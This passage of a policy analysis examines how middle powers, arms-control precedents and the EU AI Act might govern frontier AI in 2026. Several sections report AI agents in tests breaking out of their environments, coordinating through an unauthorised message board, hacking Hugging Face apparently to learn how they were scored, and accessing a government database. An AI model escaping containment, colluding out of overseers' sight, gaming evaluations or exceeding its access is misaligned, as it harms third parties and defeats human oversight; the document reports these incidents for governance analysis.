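Five states signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other fifteen September signatories, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Paris list. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed only in Paris. 24 states have signed at least one text, and India and South Korea have signed neither.

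The September Call asks more of companies than the Paris text does, but no company signed it. In Paris, Macron got two of the leading frontier developers to sign, but the text replaced the demand for mandatory testing with conditional support for outside evaluation. Wanting companies to sign may well have led to the weaker wording. The different group of states could also explain part of the change, since Britain, France and Japan had not joined the September Call.

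The Paris signatories wrote of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but set no date for them. Later, on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

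Both texts appeared within four months of the most serious loss-of-control incident publicly known at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel later described how the agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face.

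The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers. The agents pursued a good result in a way their developer had not authorised, which required no hostile aim, and the barriers meant to contain them failed.

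More cases came to light while the UN was meeting. On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. He had already signed the September Call.

The most forceful official response so far has come from inside the United States. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (November 2026). If the state wins, a court could order remedies, and neither of the two international texts provides for anything comparable.

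### Did the rift or the break-in prompt the agreements?

The wording of both texts suggests that they were responding to the break-in. The September Call says that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which closely matches what happened in July. The Paris text refers to "AI control incidents" and calls for shutdown mechanisms that work during internal use as well as after release. The agents in July escaped from a company's own tests, which would explain these details.

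Earlier warnings did not have the same effect. According to the United Nations, an expert who briefed the Security Council in September 2025 cited loss of human control as a risk. The rift between Europe and the United States was also well under way by then, but twenty states did not call for mandatory testing and a possible international institution until a year later, after a real incident.

If the rift had been the main cause, the texts would probably have included more about dependence on American technology. Even after the June cut-off, neither text includes a request for guaranteed access to frontier models or for advance notice before a government restricts one. Macron also included Bessent in the November meeting and got several American companies to sign, so he was probably not trying to build a coalition against the United States.

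The rift between the United States and Europe seems more useful for explaining who took the initiative. The American government had come to reject global oversight of AI, so Finland, Norway and France led instead. But its absence was also partly due to the Trump administration's general dislike of international regulation, which might have kept it away even if relations with Europe had been excellent.

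The exact dates have simpler explanations. The General Assembly meets every September, France happened to hold the Council presidency that month, and Macron timed his meeting to coincide with the Paris Peace Forum. The resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's call to slow down also put pressure on governments. The break-in probably caused some of that alarm, so the causes are hard to separate.

### The argument that crises unlock cooperation

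In March 2026, four months before the break-in, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues predicted something like this sequence in a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They argue that countries rarely build lasting international rules through foresight alone, because the drawbacks of agreement are immediate and the danger seems remote. A crisis makes inaction look more harmful, shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them.

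Their examples come from other fields. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to agreement on international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They find that countries respond better when institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place.

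The break-in resembles one of the AI crises that Wilkinson and colleagues imagined, in which a failure reveals that people had less control than they assumed. It was far smaller than Chernobyl or the financial crisis, and it drew a far smaller response. Some governments moved quickly from warnings to joint demands, but American opposition to global governance did not collapse. The United States and China announced their incident channel soon after the break-in, which also fits the argument, but they had already agreed in May to restart their dialogue.

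The paper's recommendations also offer a way to judge whether the autumn's agreements prepared governments for a larger crisis. The paper calls for draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and formal crisis powers for safety institutes. It also recommends technical interventions, such as shutdown protocols, and better information sharing between companies and governments. The Paris signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and made a cautious start on sharing information, but they did not agree on red lines or give the institutes new powers. Governments would therefore be only slightly better prepared for a second, more serious incident than they were for the first.

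Twenty states backed mandatory testing in September, even though the June cut-off must have increased their anxiety about access to frontier technology. This seems to weaken Wilkinson and colleagues' view that such anxiety had reduced middle powers' appetite for strict governance. But signing a statement is easy, and a better test would be whether any of these states passed a law requiring testing and enforced it against an American company whose models it needed.

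### The military AI summits

Middle powers also lead the main series of summits on military AI, Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary text. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the commitments as mostly common sense, such as using AI in compliance with international humanitarian law.

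About sixty countries endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague, including both the United States and China. About sixty also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul, including the United States but not China. Only 35 countries endorsed "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

The United States accounts for only one of the roughly 25 missing endorsements, and China had already declined to endorse the text in Seoul, so most of the fall came from other countries. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that governments unsure where they stand with Washington, and to a lesser extent with Beijing, find it difficult to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. If they are right, the rift made middle powers more cautious, which is nearly the opposite of what Franklin hoped for.

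The A Coruña summit took place only weeks after the Greenland crisis but was not a success, which suggests that anger at Washington was not enough to bring middle powers together. Support for joint texts on AI grew only later in the year, after the break-in. The comparison is imperfect, because the summits concern weapons and the autumn texts concern mostly civilian developers. A NATO member that relies on American forces has more reason to be careful about weapons than about civilian developers. Armies are also adopting AI quickly, and some governments may have become less willing to sign principles that could later restrict them.

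Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless think scaling back the summits would be a mistake. They advise middle powers to keep inviting the United States and China without worrying too much about whether they come. The summits could help countries share good practice and train their armed forces to use AI safely, partly by taking over some of the work done under an earlier US-led declaration on military AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons move very slowly, and armies in Ukraine and elsewhere are already using new AI tools in combat.

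This advice works better for testing weapons than for limiting them. Thirty-five countries can improve how their own forces test a targeting system and benefit even if no one else joins, but they cannot expect their restraint to limit American or Chinese weapons. Three of the summit hosts, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, later signed the September Call. Of the hosts, only the Netherlands also signed the Paris text, and South Korea signed neither.

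## Have smaller states ever set rules that great powers followed?

Neither the United States nor China signed the September Call or the Paris Call, so supporters of both texts have to hope that powerful outsiders will eventually follow rules that smaller states wrote. Smaller states have tried to set rules for weapons before. Ireland started the campaign that led to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Sweden set up the expert group that designed the monitoring system for a ban on nuclear tests. Canada and Norway led a treaty against landmines, and a group of non-nuclear states wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The results range from near-universal membership to no visible effect on any nuclear-armed state.

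### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, feared that many more countries would soon get them. That October he proposed a bargain at the UN. As long as nuclear tests were suspended, countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others, and the others would not develop their own.

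The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, describes strong resistance from NATO. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken confidence in American protection, and the alliance was considering plans to share American nuclear weapons among its members. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which said that more nuclear-armed states would endanger peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc in favour and 44 countries abstaining, including Western-aligned countries. At home, opposition politicians complained that "a tiny country" without a nuclear industry should leave such questions to the great powers, much as sceptics now doubt that countries without frontier developers should set rules for AI.

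Aiken won fuller resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the breakthrough came only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961 and his administration proved willing to override several NATO allies. The allies were still worried, and an American cable held by the National Security Archive records NATO secretary general Dirk Stikker's view that the commitment would affect the alliance's strength. Irish diplomats worded the 1961 resolution to avoid nuclear sharing. They also had the General Assembly adopt it by acclamation, which got around French objections.

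Ireland then largely stepped back. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty, and Aiken thought the nuclear powers should settle the details. Ireland was the first to sign when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, while all other members promised not to acquire any. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Aiken had feared far more new nuclear-armed states than the four that the Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time* (2025) lists since then: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

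Ireland's share of the credit is debatable. Both superpowers had their own reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Moscow especially wanted to keep them away from West Germany. They might have reached a similar treaty anyway. But Aiken supplied the basic bargain and kept it on the UN's agenda for three years while Washington was reluctant. The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, an outcome the conference president called "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

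### Sweden's seismologists

A ban on nuclear tests is hard to enforce unless governments can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In Geneva in 1958, Eastern and Western experts agreed that seismic waves were the only way to detect a deep underground test. Soviet experts estimated that 20 ambiguous events a year would need inspecting, while American experts estimated 100. A British proposal for about 170 monitoring posts was never carried out.

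After another inconclusive expert meeting in 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, decided that occasional meetings would never be enough. Sweden proposed a continuing group with an official mandate, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in July 1976 (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). American, Soviet and British experts each attended at least one of its first four sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

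The Group of Scientific Experts had the narrow task of specifying how an international monitoring system would work. Dahlman, who became its second chairman in 1983, explains in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that taking part did not commit any government to negotiate a ban. The experts met for four weeks a year for 20 years, and by 1978 they had a basic design in which more than 50 seismic stations would send data to international centres. They tested it mostly on natural earthquakes, so no government had to explode a bomb or reveal anything about one. In the first worldwide trial, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Sixty countries took part in the last trial, which began in 1995.

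Diplomats therefore had a working prototype when they concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. But having a prototype was not enough to get governments to accept the ban, and the negotiations succeeded only after the Cold War ended. The treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

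The monitoring network operates anyway. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The treaty's monitoring body, CTBTO (2026), replied that its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the smallest explosion the network can identify as consistent with a nuclear test. The data made a large test very unlikely but could not settle whether China had carried out a tiny one.

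### The landmine treaty

In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. He worked outside the usual disarmament conference, where a single country could block a decision. Norway hosted the final negotiations, and campaigners, who had spent years publicising the injuries that mines cause, pressed governments to accept a ban without exceptions. The treaty outlaws using, making, storing and transferring the mines. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that China, Russia and the United States did not join.

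The United States followed much of the treaty anyway. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also gave more money than any other country to clear mines. The treaty may not be the only reason, since President Clinton had been an early supporter of a ban. American restraint also depended on who was in office. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world.

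Russia, by contrast, has laid mines widely in Ukraine, and campaigners have found that Ukraine, a party to the treaty, has used them too, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension, but they had no practical way to stop a country fighting an invasion.

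Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then became the first countries to leave the treaty, in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Critics writing on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, thought that the withdrawals were mainly a show of determination and that mines might harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines, which suggests that they also wanted the weapons themselves.

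The treaty still has 162 members, including recent arrivals Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. But the treaty lost members where the fear of war was greatest, which is where a weapons ban matters most. Finland is an awkward example for supporters of AI safety cooperation, because its leaders launched the September Call only eight months after it left the landmine treaty. Estonia and Latvia signed the Call as well. Their support for limits on AI may be sincere, but they have shown that they will give up a limit if they think it leaves them exposed to a hostile neighbour.

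### The nuclear ban treaty

Austria, Mexico, Ireland and South Africa helped lead the campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. Many supporters hoped to repeat the landmine campaign by making nuclear weapons shameful to own, even for states that did not sign. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

Even countries that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's have mostly kept away from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Arms Control Today reported that Japan did not attend the members' 2025 meeting as an observer, despite strong pressure at home after Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings won the Nobel Peace Prize.

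The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expressed alarm that countries were relying on deterrence more and modernising their arsenals. Governments also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, which needed no nuclear power's consent, but they left its long-term funding unresolved, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). So far, the treaty has mostly bound countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up, though supporters can fairly say that it has been in force only since 2021 and that changing attitudes takes decades.

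### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The four cases differ in whether the great powers already wanted the rule, whether it could do any good without them, and how others could tell if someone broke it.

| | Did the great powers want it? | Could it work without them? | What would reveal a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, by the 1960s | No | Inspections of nuclear sites |
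| Test-ban monitoring | Enough to send experts | Only partly | Seismic waves |
| Landmine treaty | No | Partly, since members cleared their own land | Injuries and campaigners' reports |
| Nuclear ban treaty | No | Only for work such as helping victims | Inspections, but only in member states |

**Shared interest.** Aiken's bargain suited the superpowers because it mainly restricted other countries. The United States and China have a similar shared interest in AI, since neither wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop such weapons fits this pattern, but a limit on the most capable models would restrict the two powers themselves. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) notes the same difference in the research group's own proposal to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Non-proliferation keeps a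 dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while a halt would stop superpowers and companies from developing it at all.

Middle powers that copied Aiken would also have to accept an unequal bargain, with the strongest AI staying in American and Chinese hands. That would be harder to accept than the nuclear bargain, because non-nuclear states could live without the bomb fairly easily, while going without the best AI could make a country poorer and more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

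Some rules help the countries that adopt them even if the great powers don't follow them. A country that clears its minefields protects its farmers, whether or not Russia clears its own. In AI, a country can prepare its hospitals and power companies for AI-assisted attacks, or require incident reports from developers that sell there. But if Canada and Norway promised not to train dangerous frontier models, little would change, because neither is likely to train one. The nuclear ban treaty has the same weakness, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

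Stigma worked best against landmines, which kill civilians long after a war and which a rich army can often replace with other weapons. Governments that think they need nuclear weapons to survive have been much harder to shame. To Washington and Beijing, frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons than landmines, and ordinary people also find it useful. Campaigners would have a better chance of stigmatising particular practices, such as releasing a powerful model without outside testing, than the whole technology.

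**Technical groundwork.** Sweden's approach looks easier to copy. Governments that disagree about limits on AI could still let their experts work out how to test models, classify incidents and check compliance. The seismologists practised on earthquakes, and AI testers can practise on openly available models, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama in 2024. But experts may spend years perfecting tests that governments never require anyone to use.

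AI compares worst with these precedents in how easily outsiders can detect a breach. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, researchers checked the records of NORSAR, an American-funded seismic station in Norway, against American and Soviet nuclear test records after the Cold War and found that it had detected every test. An AI training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres might solve this, but only if the owners or governments let them in.

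Some AI accidents will be obvious, as injuries from mines are. The July break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, which made it hard to hide. If a model got round its controls inside a company and harmed nobody outside it, other governments might never hear about it.

### Private firms and rapid change

Governments owned the bombs and ran the nuclear tests, so they could keep a promise largely by giving orders to their own officials. Companies build frontier AI, so an American president who agreed to a limit would need legal powers to impose it on them, and the June order on Mythos and Fable showed how uncertain those powers are.

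Private ownership also gives smaller states leverage that Aiken did not have over the US Air Force, because European regulators can fine American companies that sell in Europe. Middle powers can also ask companies to sign agreements directly, as nine companies did in Paris. But a company can drop such a promise almost immediately, whereas countries leaving the landmine treaty had to give six months' notice.

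Speed is a more serious problem. Ireland's campaign took ten years to produce a treaty, and the Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty. The seismologists could take that long because an underground explosion shook the ground in much the same way in 1996 as in 1976. Anthropic was withholding Mythos in April 2026 and had offered the public a version of it by June. If negotiators had written a limit around the April model, they would probably have needed to revise it before most parliaments had ratified it.

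Dahlman warns that even seismic systems fixed by treaty risk becoming obsolete as science improves. An AI agreement would therefore need a technical body that could update tests and thresholds without a new treaty. Governments would have to accept some future rules before knowing what they were, which none of these four treaties required on nearly the same scale.

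## What can the EU do with its market and its laws?

The EU can update AI safety rules without a new treaty, though only for its own market. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission revise the thresholds that determine which models face the strictest rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate and fine the companies that provide those models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. It is less certain that the Commission can use them well, or that they will change how American companies behave outside Europe.

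### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into chatbots, agents and other products. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties have applied since August 2025.

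Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51 of the Act (European Commission's consolidated text), a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission judges with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers, that its abilities or impact are equivalent.

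The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The extra duties are in Article 55, which Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They do not need the Commission's permission to release it.

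### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these very general duties into more specific steps. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each new model and, in many cases, arrange outside evaluation. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But each company still sets its own acceptable levels of risk, much as it can under the Paris Call.

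Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers either to sign or to comply with the three chapters in another way. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives the Code more legal weight than any of the summit texts.

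### What changed in the summer of 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its strongest tool is the power under Article 93 to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Detailed rules on how companies must give access and how the Commission picks independent experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

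These powers took effect on schedule, although the EU had just delayed other parts of the Act. The "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the law, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.

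The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Office now enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices when the same company provides both an AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT is one example. The omnibus gave ordinary business uses of AI more time, but it did not relax the rules for frontier models, and it gave Brussels more authority over the companies that build them.

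### The first enforcement cases

The powers took effect just after two security incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had informed the Commission before going public, officials said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission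 had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient. The formal requests covered security, including whether the companies tested models in environments the models could not escape, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

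In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine or a recall under the rules for general-purpose models.

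EU enforcement can take years. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. An AI case that opened in January 2027 and moved at the same pace would lead to its first fine in early 2029, when the models involved would be badly out of date.

### Will companies follow EU rules everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies sometimes adopt an EU standard worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several, and no foreign government has to agree. She argues that this happens only if the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, and a separate product for Europe would be costly to make. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving. The AI Act meets this last condition fairly well, because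 it covers any model on sale in Europe, wherever the developer trained it.

The EU meets the condition on market size most easily. It has about 450 million people, many of them rich enough to pay for AI, and its banks and manufacturers are valuable customers. But a developer that is short of computing power might be able to sell the same capacity elsewhere, in which case leaving Europe would cost it less than the value of its European sales.

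Enforcement capacity is a weaker point for the EU. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on loss of control and on AI that improves itself. The panel includes several of the field's best-known researchers, but most of them have other jobs.

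A team this size can send detailed questions to the few companies at the frontier, but it would struggle to repeat their tests on every important model. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a developer used and the results of its evaluations.

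A provider that breaks the AI Act's rules can face a very large fine or lose access to the EU market, and no federal law in the United States imposes similar penalties. But the Act sets no limit on a model's capabilities, and some American states are catching up on procedural requirements. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while the Code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach.

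Whether a company can easily split its product by region depends on which part of the work the rule affects. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive. A company also has little reason to run two sets of tests for biological weapons risk, or to protect the same model's weights better in Dublin than in California. It can much more easily limit where it releases a model. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy alone in the spring of 2023, after the Italian data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most other countries. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

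The June cut-off hit every user only because Washington's order turned on nationality. A rule about location is much easier to follow.

A Brussels effect therefore seems fairly likely for testing, security and risk management, which companies carry out once for each model, but unlikely for release dates and product features. Other governments could also copy EU rules, but the survey by Schwab and colleagues found no legal duty outside the EU to evaluate models.

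### What a fine would cost

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with $50 billion in annual turnover, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion.

To compare that with the cost of leaving Europe, suppose for illustration that the provider earns 10% of its revenue, or $5 billion a year, in the EU and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying to run its models. Suppose also that a new model would raise its European sales by a fifth.

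| | Lost revenue | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible fine | none | $1.5 billion, once |
| Leaving the EU for a year | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Releasing a new model three months late in the EU | $250 million | $100 million |

On these assumptions, the provider would rather pay even the largest fine than leave the EU for a year, as long as the EU brings in more than 7.5% of its revenue. Below that share, a year's absence would cost less than the fine, but a company that left would probably stay away longer and would risk losing multinational customers who want the same supplier everywhere. A threat to leave the EU over a single fine is therefore not very credible.

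A delay is far cheaper, at $100 million for the three months needed to remove the risk of a fine. If the provider saw a 10% chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss from releasing on time would be $150 million, so it would do better to wait. If it put the chance below about 7%, it would do better to release on time. Fines are also likely to be well below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted.

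The cap is also based on the previous financial year's revenue, so it lags when a company is growing. A provider whose revenue had just doubled from $25 billion to $50 billion would face a fine of at most $750 million. A recall is a much stronger threat because, if it covered the provider's main models, it would cost about as much as leaving the market and last until the Commission was satisfied.

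### Models that stay inside the company

The July break-in and Anthropic's incidents all happened during testing. This is a problem for the Commission because the Act may not cover testing. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption includes testing. If they are right, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months without coming under the EU's rules.

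The Commission has several replies. Article 55 refers to risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act's exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply when a company uses a model internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the summer's incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

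This argument is strongest when a company already sells the model, or a closely related one, in Europe. The company then has to assess the risks of developing that model, and a break-in during a test is good evidence that it assessed them badly. The argument is much weaker for a model that a company trains in California, uses only for its own research and never sells. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably produce the first official decision on how far the law reaches, which the EU's judges might then change.

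### Better algorithms and the 10^25 threshold

The 10^25 threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold three years later with about 4 × 10^23 operations, a twenty-seventh as many. The threshold also excludes extra computation that a model uses while answering.

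This is less of a problem at the frontier, where companies use more efficient algorithms to build stronger models and still spend heavily on training. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold. The Act is more likely to miss a cheaper model from a smaller developer that matches the dangerous abilities frontier models had a year earlier.

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can do so through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law and normally gives the European Parliament and member governments three months to object. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the thresholds.

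Lowering the computation threshold and designating models one by one both require good technical staff. A lower threshold would catch efficient models, but it would also bring in many harmless ones, and 36 evaluators would have to spend time on providers' appeals. Designating models individually avoids that, but someone has to notice a dangerous model first. The threshold's advantage is that a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. It makes sense to keep a threshold for early warning and rely more on capability tests afterwards, if the AI Office can run them.

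### American pressure and withheld models

The US government already treats some European digital rules as trade barriers, so a large fine on OpenAI could lead to new tariffs. Brookings thinks the United States could also respond to a middle-power AI coalition by tightening conditions in cloud contracts, or by using the trade law it applies to semiconductor imports on national security grounds. It might respond to a fine in the same ways. The Commission would then have to weigh AI safety against the interests of European carmakers, and its AI evaluators would not make that decision.

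Pressure has not stopped EU enforcement so far. In the last week of July, just before the AI powers took effect, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros, according to Fortune (2026). California is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to present a European case about the same events as an attack on American business. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and EU officials hope this will make a global agreement easier, according to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises. But the president still controls much of trade policy, so carmakers could still face tariffs in the near term.

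The EU can do less if a company or the US government withholds a model. In the spring, when Anthropic had not yet shared Mythos with European authorities, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to the IAPP. The Act gives the Commission a much clearer right to examine models on the European market than models a company has never offered there. A company loses sales by withholding a model, but a government that orders it to do so bears little of that loss.

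If the Commission used its strongest penalty and recalled a popular model, it would do to European hospitals and software firms roughly what Washington did in June, though with published rules and a right of appeal. The more Europeans depend on a model, the more a recall would hurt them, and the more reluctant the Commission would be to order one.

### Regulation or capability?

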